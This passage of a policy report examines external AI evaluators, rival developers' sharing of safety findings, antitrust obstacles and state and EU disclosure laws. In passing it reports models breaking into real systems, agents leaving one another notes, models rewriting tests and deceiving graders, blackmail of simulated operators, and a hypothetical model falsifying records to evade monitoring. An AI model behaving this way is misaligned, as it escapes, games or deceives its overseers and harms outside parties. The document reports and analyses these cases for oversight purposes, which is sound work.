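Outsiders can compare the public and private versions of one claim. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up research significantly but had not doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was accurate but gave readers a different impression from the one its staff had.

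Also on 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A developer that enforces its own threshold has an incentive to interpret a borderline measurement favourably, and METR interpreted the same data differently from Anthropic.

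The table compares the terms of METR's three main publications on developers' risks in 2026, leaving aside the Hugging Face investigation.

| Exercise | What METR saw | What the developer could control | What the developer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, four companies | Best internal models, raw reasoning traces, other non-public information | Disclosure of its own non-public facts, and whether to leave silently | Some supporting detail, but nothing METR considered important except where noted |
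| October review of Anthropic's misalignment argument | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redactions and a veto over the whole review | Nothing |
| November assessment of Anthropic's research speed | Internal data, interviews, scores of unreleased models | Redactions of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had the most power over the October review but did not use it, and it cut heavily from the November review, over which it had less power. The subjects of the reviews probably explain this better than the contract terms do, since facts about a company's research speed are more useful to rivals than evidence about misalignment.

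### Can evaluators criticise their hosts?

Critics often complain that evaluators come from the same small community as the people they assess. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and the UK AI Security Institute also hired senior researchers from those companies. People who share friends, assumptions and career prospects with a developer's staff may overlook the same dangers, or hesitate to embarrass a future employer. Defenders reply that few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and that financial regulators recruit from banks for the same reason. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and evaluators. These would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but also shrink an already small pool of experts.

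Developers can also withdraw their cooperation, at least where no law requires an audit. A reader commenting on METR's Frontier Risk Report wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does. In a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Barnes said that METR's work up to then was not meaningful oversight, partly because METR had no formal permission under its confidentiality agreements to raise an alarm. The terms have since improved, and METR can now disclose whether a developer used its right to redact and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

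METR has also published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to its hosts, including its correction of OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack. This shows that an evaluator can criticise a developer and still be invited back. But METR's own admissions suggest that it has held back some criticism, and its published conclusions don't show how much.

Evaluators have few staff for the amount of material they must review. After Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real systems during tests, it searched roughly 481 million transcripts for other cases, and an automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million of them. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read them all. Two and a half people working for 11 weeks can only read a sample of such records or give them to AI models to review, and those may be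 the same models that are under suspicion.

A small outside team can still prompt a company to search its own records more thoroughly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting material for METR, and they found a fourth incident, from January, in the missing set before METR had read any of the material.

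Money could ease the shortage. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, and Anthropic and Accenture are considering far larger sums. But staff and access will not be enough. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues that expertise and repeatable tests also matter, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports widespread questions about the state of the science. As Cotra points out, nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, so even a thorough and completely independent auditor would have no agreed test for it.

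### Evaluators that developers choose and pay

Developers also choose their evaluators, and sometimes pay them. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though it takes free access and computing credits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture, a commercial contractor, even though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it also earns money by helping companies and governments deploy AI, and bad news about a leading model could hurt that business. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict with Enron, which paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000, the year before Enron collapsed.

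An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much these arrangements can matter. Factories there used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution, and auditors tended to report levels just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In a study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed the system for about half of several hundred plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants reduced their pollution.

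The rechecks would be the hardest part to copy. A second inspector can measure a chimney's emissions, but no equally simple measurement exists for a model's hidden goals. Random assignment also needs a supply of qualified evaluators, and a newcomer might spend months learning one developer's systems. Central funding and a second evaluator with access to the same confidential evidence would be easier to arrange. The second evaluator could at least say whether the first one's conclusions follow from that evidence. Having several evaluators in each company, as the forum requested, would make this second review possible.

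### Government testers

Publicly funded testers avoid one of these conflicts because they do not need developers' fees. One of them, the UK AI Security Institute, has published unflattering results about models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Government testers can also draw on classified knowledge, which helps them judge whether a model could help someone develop a weapon. But governments have their own interests, and may want their countries' companies to do well or prefer to keep a dangerous capability secret.

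Their access can be as fragile as METR's. On 9 September, Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute for testing. That same month, Anthropic promised to embed evaluators and hired Accenture. A developer that can refuse one examiner and invite another has considerable influence over what the public hears, even if it never edits a report.

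The United States has also reportedly asked developers to let its own agencies test new models before the UK institute does. There is a case for this, since the leading Western developers are American and their government would have to respond first to a danger. But testing in sequence takes longer than testing in parallel, and developers rarely delay a release for long. The UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so even a short wait could use up most of its time. The US and UK institutes avoided this problem in 2024 by testing an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet together before its release.

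## How do rival developers share safety findings with one another?

An evaluator embedded at one developer may find a fault that rivals' models also have. If the evaluator is not free to tell the rivals, they depend on the developer to do so. Developers share some findings through published research, an industry body and direct contact between researchers, but each has a reason to share less than would benefit them all.

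### Three developers, three findings

Suppose developers A, B and C have each discovered a different cause of cheating in their own models. A has found that a reward based only on passing tests teaches a model to rewrite the tests. If A tells B and C, it loses 3 units through staff time, possible embarrassment and whatever the finding reveals about how A trains its models. A gets 1 unit back, because an accident at any AI company would hurt A's business too. B and C gain 2 units each, because they can fix their own training.

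If only A shares, it has a net loss of 2 units (1 − 3). If all three share, each loses 3, gains 1 from its own finding and gains 2 from each of the others' findings, for a net gain of 2 (1 + 2 + 2 − 3). If nobody shares, everyone gets 0. All three would therefore prefer that everyone shares than that nobody does, but A does even better, gaining 4, if the other two share and it doesn't.

| How many rivals share | A's result if it shares | A's result if it stays silent |
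|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 4 |

Silence is worth 2 units more than sharing in every row. If A looks only at this one decision, it will stay silent whatever it expects B and C to do. B and C face the same choice, so all three stay silent and end up with nothing.

These figures are invented, and how much a developer loses by sharing depends on the finding. It might lose almost nothing by passing on a warning about one faulty training task, but could lose far more than 3 units by describing a whole reward system. If A lost less than 1 unit by sharing, it would still gain overall even if nobody else shared.

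### What would make sharing pay

Developers deal with one another repeatedly, which can change the result. Suppose all three share in each round, but stop for good once they notice that someone has held back. A company that keeps sharing earns 2 units a round. A company that holds back earns 4 in that round and nothing afterwards. If the chance of another round is *p*, steady sharing earns 2 ÷ (1 − *p*) in total on average, which at least matches the 4 from holding back when *p* is a half or more.

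This assumes that the other companies always notice when one withholds a finding, but they can't easily tell that company from one that found nothing. If they notice with probability *q*, sharing is worthwhile only when *q* is at least (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*, where *p* is the chance of another round. If that chance is 90%, they need to notice about one withheld finding in nine. If it is 60%, they need to notice two in three. Outside evaluators could help, since they may know that a company had something to share.

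Reciprocity works faster if the companies can exclude those that don't contribute. If only contributors see the shared findings, a company that shares nothing gets 0 instead of 4, while a company that shares with two others still gets 2. But a company that starts sharing only breaks even if one other joins and loses 2 if none do, so each company needs some assurance that the others will join.

A rule can supply that assurance. A penalty of more than 2 units for withholding a finding would make sharing the better choice in every row of the table. A rule could also reduce the cost of sharing, for example by protecting companies from lawsuits over what they disclose. Neither approach does much about findings a company never made because it didn't look.

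### Published research

Every rival can read what a developer publishes, including rivals that publish nothing, so publication is the most useful channel for the field and the easiest to exploit. Cotra thinks companies mostly rely on it to learn about one another's work, even though papers are filtered before release.

Rival developers sometimes publish safety research together. In July 2025, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a group of about 40 researchers, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, academics and independent evaluators, in writing a paper on reading models' reasoning traces to catch misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that current models often have to write out their reasoning to complete hard tasks, which gives monitors an unusual chance to spot bad intentions. It warns that developers could easily lose this chance by training models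 to make their traces look presentable, or by adopting designs that let models reason in internal numbers instead of text.

The paper asked developers to measure how monitorable their models are, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding how to train models and whether to release them. OpenAI has since done much of this. It published a set of monitorability tests in December 2025 and unflattering results for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Google's account of its accidental penalty also showed rivals how a training choice can affect traces.

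The joint paper probably deserves only part of the credit. OpenAI had made a similar case when it launched o1 in 2024, and its researchers published experiments on the danger of training models' reasoning traces in March 2025. The paper's main contribution was getting staff at three competitors to publicly endorse the same measurements. It did not commit their employers to a minimum score, and a company could abandon readable traces for a faster design without breaking any agreement.

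### What passes through the Frontier Model Forum

Four developers set up the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in July 2023. Its members are now Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Unlike a journal, it can restrict findings to companies that have agreed to its terms. In March 2025, the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that every member had signed a voluntary agreement to share information.

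The agreement covers three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes:

- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) and poisoned training data
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them
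- capabilities of concern, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems and "model autonomy"

Companies that receive information may use it for only nine purposes, including evaluations, safeguards, incident response and safety research. This partly addresses the drawback of sharing in the worked case, because rivals may not use a company's warning to improve their products. They might still find it hard to disregard a useful training method once they have learned about it.

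In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information in all three categories during the first year, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. In May, the Forum called the results "promising" and said the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

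Outsiders can't check how much the exchange has achieved. The Forum has not said how many findings each company contributed, or given an example of a fault that one member fixed because another reported it. The full agreement is also private. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online forum, notes that this leaves it unclear how, or whether, anyone enforces the agreement. The comment also makes a good case for private exchange, arguing that a company's legal and communications staff may allow researchers to send rivals a finding but not to publish it.

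The published descriptions of the three categories focus mainly on misuse and security, and none is specifically about misbehaviour by models. A model that rewrites tests has a flaw that compromises its "intended functionality", which would fit the first category if members read it broadly, but all the examples in that category involve someone trying to defeat a safeguard or corrupt a model. Model autonomy comes closer, but it describes what a model is able to do, so a developer could report that its agents can work unsupervised for a day without mentioning that they deceived their grader for part of that time.

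The Forum calls this scope "deliberately narrow". It argues that a defined set of risks brings together the teams that work on them and spares them reports they can't use. That is a sensible way for competitors to start sharing findings, but in May 2026, when the Forum made this argument, OpenAI's agents in training were starting to leave notes for one another. No public evidence shows whether OpenAI told the other members before July. An early warning could have prompted them to look for message boards on their own systems.

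The same brief argues that voluntary sharing works better than formal incident reports for near misses and early warnings. It adds that companies would share less if sharing a finding could require them to report it to a regulator. This is plausible, but companies also have an interest in keeping near misses from regulators.

Rival developers cooperate most easily when they are all victims. The blog post *Frontier Model Forum* cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing ways to detect distillation by Chinese companies. Each company gains directly if the others block the same copier, and none has to admit a fault in its own training. Sharing jailbreaks is similar because the attacker is partly to blame. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a scale in November for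 rating how serious a jailbreak is. A common scale helps companies decide which warnings to act on first, and nothing prevents the Forum from developing one for misbehaviour by models.

Membership limits the exchange too. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers do not belong to the Forum, although it plans to try sharing with other frontier companies. In August, another industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, announced plans for its own exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

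### What the companies' own policies promise

Companies could make sharing more predictable by committing to it in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%.

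The companies' scores varied more on information sharing. Anthropic and G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, each scored 90%, while seven companies scored 25% or less. The criterion covers sharing with governments as well as with other developers, so a high score does not necessarily mean that a company promises to share much with its rivals.

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum were among the 12 companies. The other six included G42, which was not one of the seven low scorers, so at least two members must have scored 25% or less. Those members had signed an agreement to share information but promised little or nothing about it in their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies commit to in writing, which may differ from what they do. But a company can more easily stop sharing quietly if it never promised to share, and the other members have less reason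 to expect the sharing to continue.

The study found larger gaps in commitments to look for previously unknown risks, where most companies scored near zero. This also affects sharing, because a company that looks only for risks it already knows about will have few new ones to report to its rivals.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards on its own models, such as filters that would have interrupted the tests. Both published their results on 27 August.

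The exercise avoided some of the problems in the worked case. Each side could see what the other contributed and would notice if the other collected the results and then stayed silent. Both risked similar embarrassment.

Anthropic used simulated scenarios to test whether models would help with misuse, flatter users, sabotage work or act to preserve themselves. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that none of the models appeared seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more readily helped with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Every model tested from both companies tried at least once to blackmail its simulated operator when given a strong incentive and a clear opportunity.

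OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's standing instructions well when a user's request conflicted with them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual questions without internet access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. This comparison is useful even though neither result reveals a serious fault, because a company that tests only its own models might assume that its balance between caution and error is normal.

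The exercise had clear limits. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's released models through developer interfaces, without access to training records or weights. Each company knew its own models much better than the other's, which makes the scores hard to compare exactly. The scenarios were artificial, and the tests did not include GPT-5, which OpenAI had launched by the time the results came out.

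The two companies do not appear to have published a second joint round. Researchers at both said at the time that they wanted more collaboration, but relations were strained. Anthropic had recently cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing it of breaking terms that forbid using the model to build competing products. Anthropic has continued to test rivals' models on its own, and in October 2025 it released Petri, a free tool that automates tests similar to those in the exercise. Outsiders can use it to repeat some of the work, but not on models with relaxed safeguards.

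More recent cooperation has been less visible. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and compared this to cooperation between airlines. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), which reported his remarks, does not describe any findings the three companies exchanged.

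### Is competition law in the way?

Informal contact between researchers would be the fastest way to pass on a warning. Schnabel and Crane (2026) report in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that companies' lawyers discourage such contact because they worry about antitrust (competition) law. An engineer who notices AI agents leaving notes for one another may therefore be unable to phone a counterpart at another lab.

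American law forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those that fix prices or divide up customers. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it. The table applies these principles to five things AI developers might do, though the outcome of an actual case would depend on its details.

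| What the developers do | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One company publishes a fault and its remedy | Very low | It has made no agreement with a rival |
| Companies privately exchange jailbreaks, faults and fixes | Low, if they share nothing else | The exchange improves products and leaves each company free to compete |
| Companies agree on a common safety test | Low to moderate | A shared standard can help customers, but can also shut out smaller rivals |
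| Companies exchange launch dates, prices or plans for training runs | High | Each can adjust its own plans to compete less |
| Companies agree to delay a release or slow development | Very high | They restrict what customers can buy |

A finding about misbehaviour can reveal confidential information about how a model was trained. For example, a company explaining when its model began rewriting tests might reveal the size and timing of a training run that it hasn't announced. It could usually remove those details before sharing the finding, or have an intermediary edit the finding first.

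An agreement between competitors can break antitrust law even if it is meant to improve safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers over a joint research programme on pollution controls, alleging that they had used the programme to delay the new equipment by agreeing not to compete over it. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers could misuse an exchange of safety findings in the same way, for instance by agreeing that none of them will adopt an expensive monitoring system before the others.

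American regulators have not said clearly which exchanges of AI safety findings they would accept. In the last weeks of the Biden administration, they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000, without replacing them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained about this in May and asked for the new guidelines to protect joint work on AI safety and security. Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, made a similar request to Congress, testifying that effective sharing depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export control law allow (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

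Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and Congress later added legal protection. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, argues that no equivalent protects the sharing of information about AI threats. A bill from Schiff, a Democrat, and the Republican Jim Banks would give developers a defence in court if they had collaborated in good faith and only to address a covered risk. According to Claims Journal, those risks include loss of control over AI systems, so the bill could protect exchanges about some kinds of model misbehaviour. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption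 in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

Regulators' most prominent comments have concerned a proposed slowdown in AI development rather than the sharing of safety findings. In September, Amodei called for an antitrust exemption that would let rivals coordinate such a slowdown. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and was worried about barriers to new competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported similar hostility from the administration.

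These objections apply much more strongly to a joint slowdown than to a warning about a faulty reward. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts about coordinated delays in releasing new capabilities, and most of those it quoted opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they describe. Developers could request a letter covering only the sharing of misbehaviour findings, which would be easier to approve than one that also covered a slowdown.

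Existing law may already allow much of this work. In Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins argued that developers have more room to cooperate than the antitrust debate suggests, and Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. But Lawfare points out that the mere perception of legal risk can deter cautious companies. These views can both be right, because a chief executive can order a legal review of one important project, while an engineer with a minor warning may not share it.

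Competition law does not explain why the Forum's categories leave out misbehaviour. Since 2025, members have exchanged jailbreaks and security flaws under arrangements designed to comply with that law, and describing how a model cheats is no more obviously anticompetitive than describing how to get past its safeguards. Embarrassment and the risk of revealing training methods are more likely reasons, and an antitrust exemption would not remove either of them.

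### Staff who speak together

Employees of rival developers can also speak publicly without waiting for their companies to agree. In July 2026, staff at competing firms signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about the pace of frontier AI development. That is the most legally sensitive subject in the table, but an employee's signature does not commit an employer to delay anything. American law also gives competitors broad freedom to jointly ask the government for new rules, even ones that would reduce competition.

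After Altman and Elon Musk welcomed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow development in a way that could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?* reports the plaintiffs' argument that binding safety rules should come from governments, which are accountable to the public. The plaintiffs have not proved that the companies agreed to anything, and publicly supporting an idea does not necessarily mean agreeing to carry it out.

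A joint letter can show each company that its rivals' staff have similar worries, which may make it less afraid of being the only one to act. But a letter can't replace an exchange of findings. An engineer who has seen a model cheat during training can sign the same public letter as an engineer at another lab, but will usually need the company's permission to tell that engineer what the model did.

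## What does the law already make developers disclose?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed rules on what frontier developers must disclose. Developers must report some incidents, and an engineer who needs permission to tell a rival about a model's misbehaviour may have a legal right to tell the government. Under all four sets of rules, officials receive information that the public does not. The three state laws define a reportable incident so narrowly that a developer could leave out much of what happened in 2026.

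### Three state laws built on one model

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024, then signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

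A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, outside evaluators, the security of its model weights and the risks of internal deployment. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and can change them if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

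When a large developer releases a model, SB 53 requires it to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer can include this summary in a system card. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It does not require a summary for a model that the developer never releases.

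Companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These requirements don't apply to voluntary reports.

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, only after negotiating changes to it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the amended version became law on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the original text with text close to that of California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act sets lower fines than the original proposal and does not require third-party audits or include whistleblower protections.

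The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* goes further than SB 53 in some respects. Companies must describe their practices "in detail" and report incidents sooner. The act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers. This office can consider adding reporting and publication requirements without a new law.

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats most of California's text and adds compulsory audits.

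### The European rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to companies anywhere that put a general-purpose model on the European market. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Whatever its revenue, the developer of such a model must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

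A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

Under the safety chapter, signatories give the AI Office their full safety framework and a detailed report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on sale. The AI Office sees far more than California's officials, who are entitled only to summaries of some of this material. Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators test each model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where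 this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Over 10²⁶ training calculations and $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Providers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10²⁵ calculations |
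| What they publish | Safety framework, and risk summaries at release | The same | The same, plus an audit summary and a redacted audit report | Summary of training content, and some summaries under the Code |
| What only officials receive | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | The same | The same | Incident reports, full frameworks and model reports, technical documents |
| Incidents they report | Death or injury after theft of weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, some deception of the developer | The same | The same | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, serious cybersecurity breaches (Code) |
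| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (Code) |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

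In all three states, a developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Smaller companies that train frontier models also have to report incidents, but the penalties in the table apply only to large ones.

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so a single Californian penalty would hardly matter to it. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million, though the Commission would have to prove a breach and could impose much less. A company deciding whether to report an awkward incident still risks a far larger fine in Europe.

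### Illinois's audits

A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. California's SB 53 would have required similar audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped the requirement before passing the bill (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025).

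The Illinois auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company published. The company can require auditors to read this information on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor must then report any material departures from the rules, assess the company's internal controls in detail, and describe its own methods, its conflicts of interest and the information it reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings.

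This gives readers more than most voluntary reviews do, because the company cannot veto publication or withdraw without breaking the law. But the auditor checks whether the company complies, not whether its models are safe, so a company that promises little in its framework can pass by keeping those promises. The audit also covers only the section of the Act on frameworks and published reports. Incident reporting is in another section, so an auditor would examine it mainly where the company's own framework mentions it.

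The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, but it may not tie payment to the audit's result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, so it's unclear whether a consulting firm that earns money installing a developer's models for other clients could audit that developer. Illinois doesn't assign auditors randomly or pay them from a central fund, measures that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest.

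The Act entitles the Illinois emergency management agency and the Attorney General to a copy of the audit report with the permitted redactions, so state officials don't automatically see more than the public does. They might need to open an investigation to check whether a redaction hides a serious failure.

### One break-in under four laws

Suppose a large developer tests the hacking skills of a model it has not released. The model reaches the internet, breaks into a software company's servers and copies some passwords. The clean-up costs the victim $300,000, and nobody is hurt. The developer discovers this on 1 March 2027, when all four sets of rules are in force.

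The three states define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. The fact that the model is unreleased makes no difference, since the definition of a frontier model depends on training calculations. But the event must also belong to one of four categories:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
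- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The first and third categories require an injury. The most natural reading of the second requires harm on the scale of the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and $300,000 is far below $1 billion. A lawyer could argue that it also covers smaller harm from an event that might have become a catastrophe, but a developer that wanted to stay silent would have the easier argument. The fourth category doesn't apply if the model used a connection that someone had left open. The developer would therefore probably not have to report the break-in to any of the three states.

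Suppose the model also falsified its activity records to evade the developer's monitoring. This could meet the fourth category, which excludes deception only when it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. A hacking test is designed to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exclusion probably wouldn't apply. The developer would still have to decide, before any official knew about the event, whether the deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

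If the developer decided that the incident qualified, it would have until 4 March to tell Illinois's emergency management agency and Attorney General, and until 16 March to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. New York's deadline would also be 4 March, but its law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in that state. The law might not cover a prototype that staff in San Francisco built and ran on computers in Texas, unless breaking into a server in New York counts as operating there.

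A signatory to the European Code would normally have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so its deadline would be 6 March. The duty would apply even if nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived its developer. It is unclear whether the duty covers the prototype, because the AI Act excludes models used for research and prototyping before they reach the market. However, the Commission's guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large pretraining run as the same model. If the prototype shared its pretraining run with a model already on sale in Europe, the developer would probably have to report the break-in. If it came from a new run, the developer would have a good argument for not reporting it.

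The public may not learn anything from these reports, because all three states exempt them from public-records laws and plan to publish only anonymised totals. California's first annual report is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029, so an incident reported in Illinois in March 2027 might not appear in the state's totals for almost two years.

None of the four sets of rules requires officials to warn other developers. The states can pass reports to other government bodies, and the EU binds its officials to confidentiality. The software company that was attacked has no right to the report either. Any member of the public can report an incident to the states, so the company could do so if it knew whose model had attacked it. Hugging Face didn't know whose model was responsible when it published its first account.

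New York's lawmakers had passed a wider definition in June 2025, which included a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The developer in the example would have found it harder to argue that this definition did not apply. But officials could also receive thousands of trivial reports under a broad rule, since agents often do small things that nobody requested. The hypothetical model that rewrites its own tests would probably not qualify under either version, even if it cheated often.

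### The first year of SB 53

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in early February 2026 and rated its cybersecurity risk as "high". OpenAI's safety framework required safeguards to stop models with that rating from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

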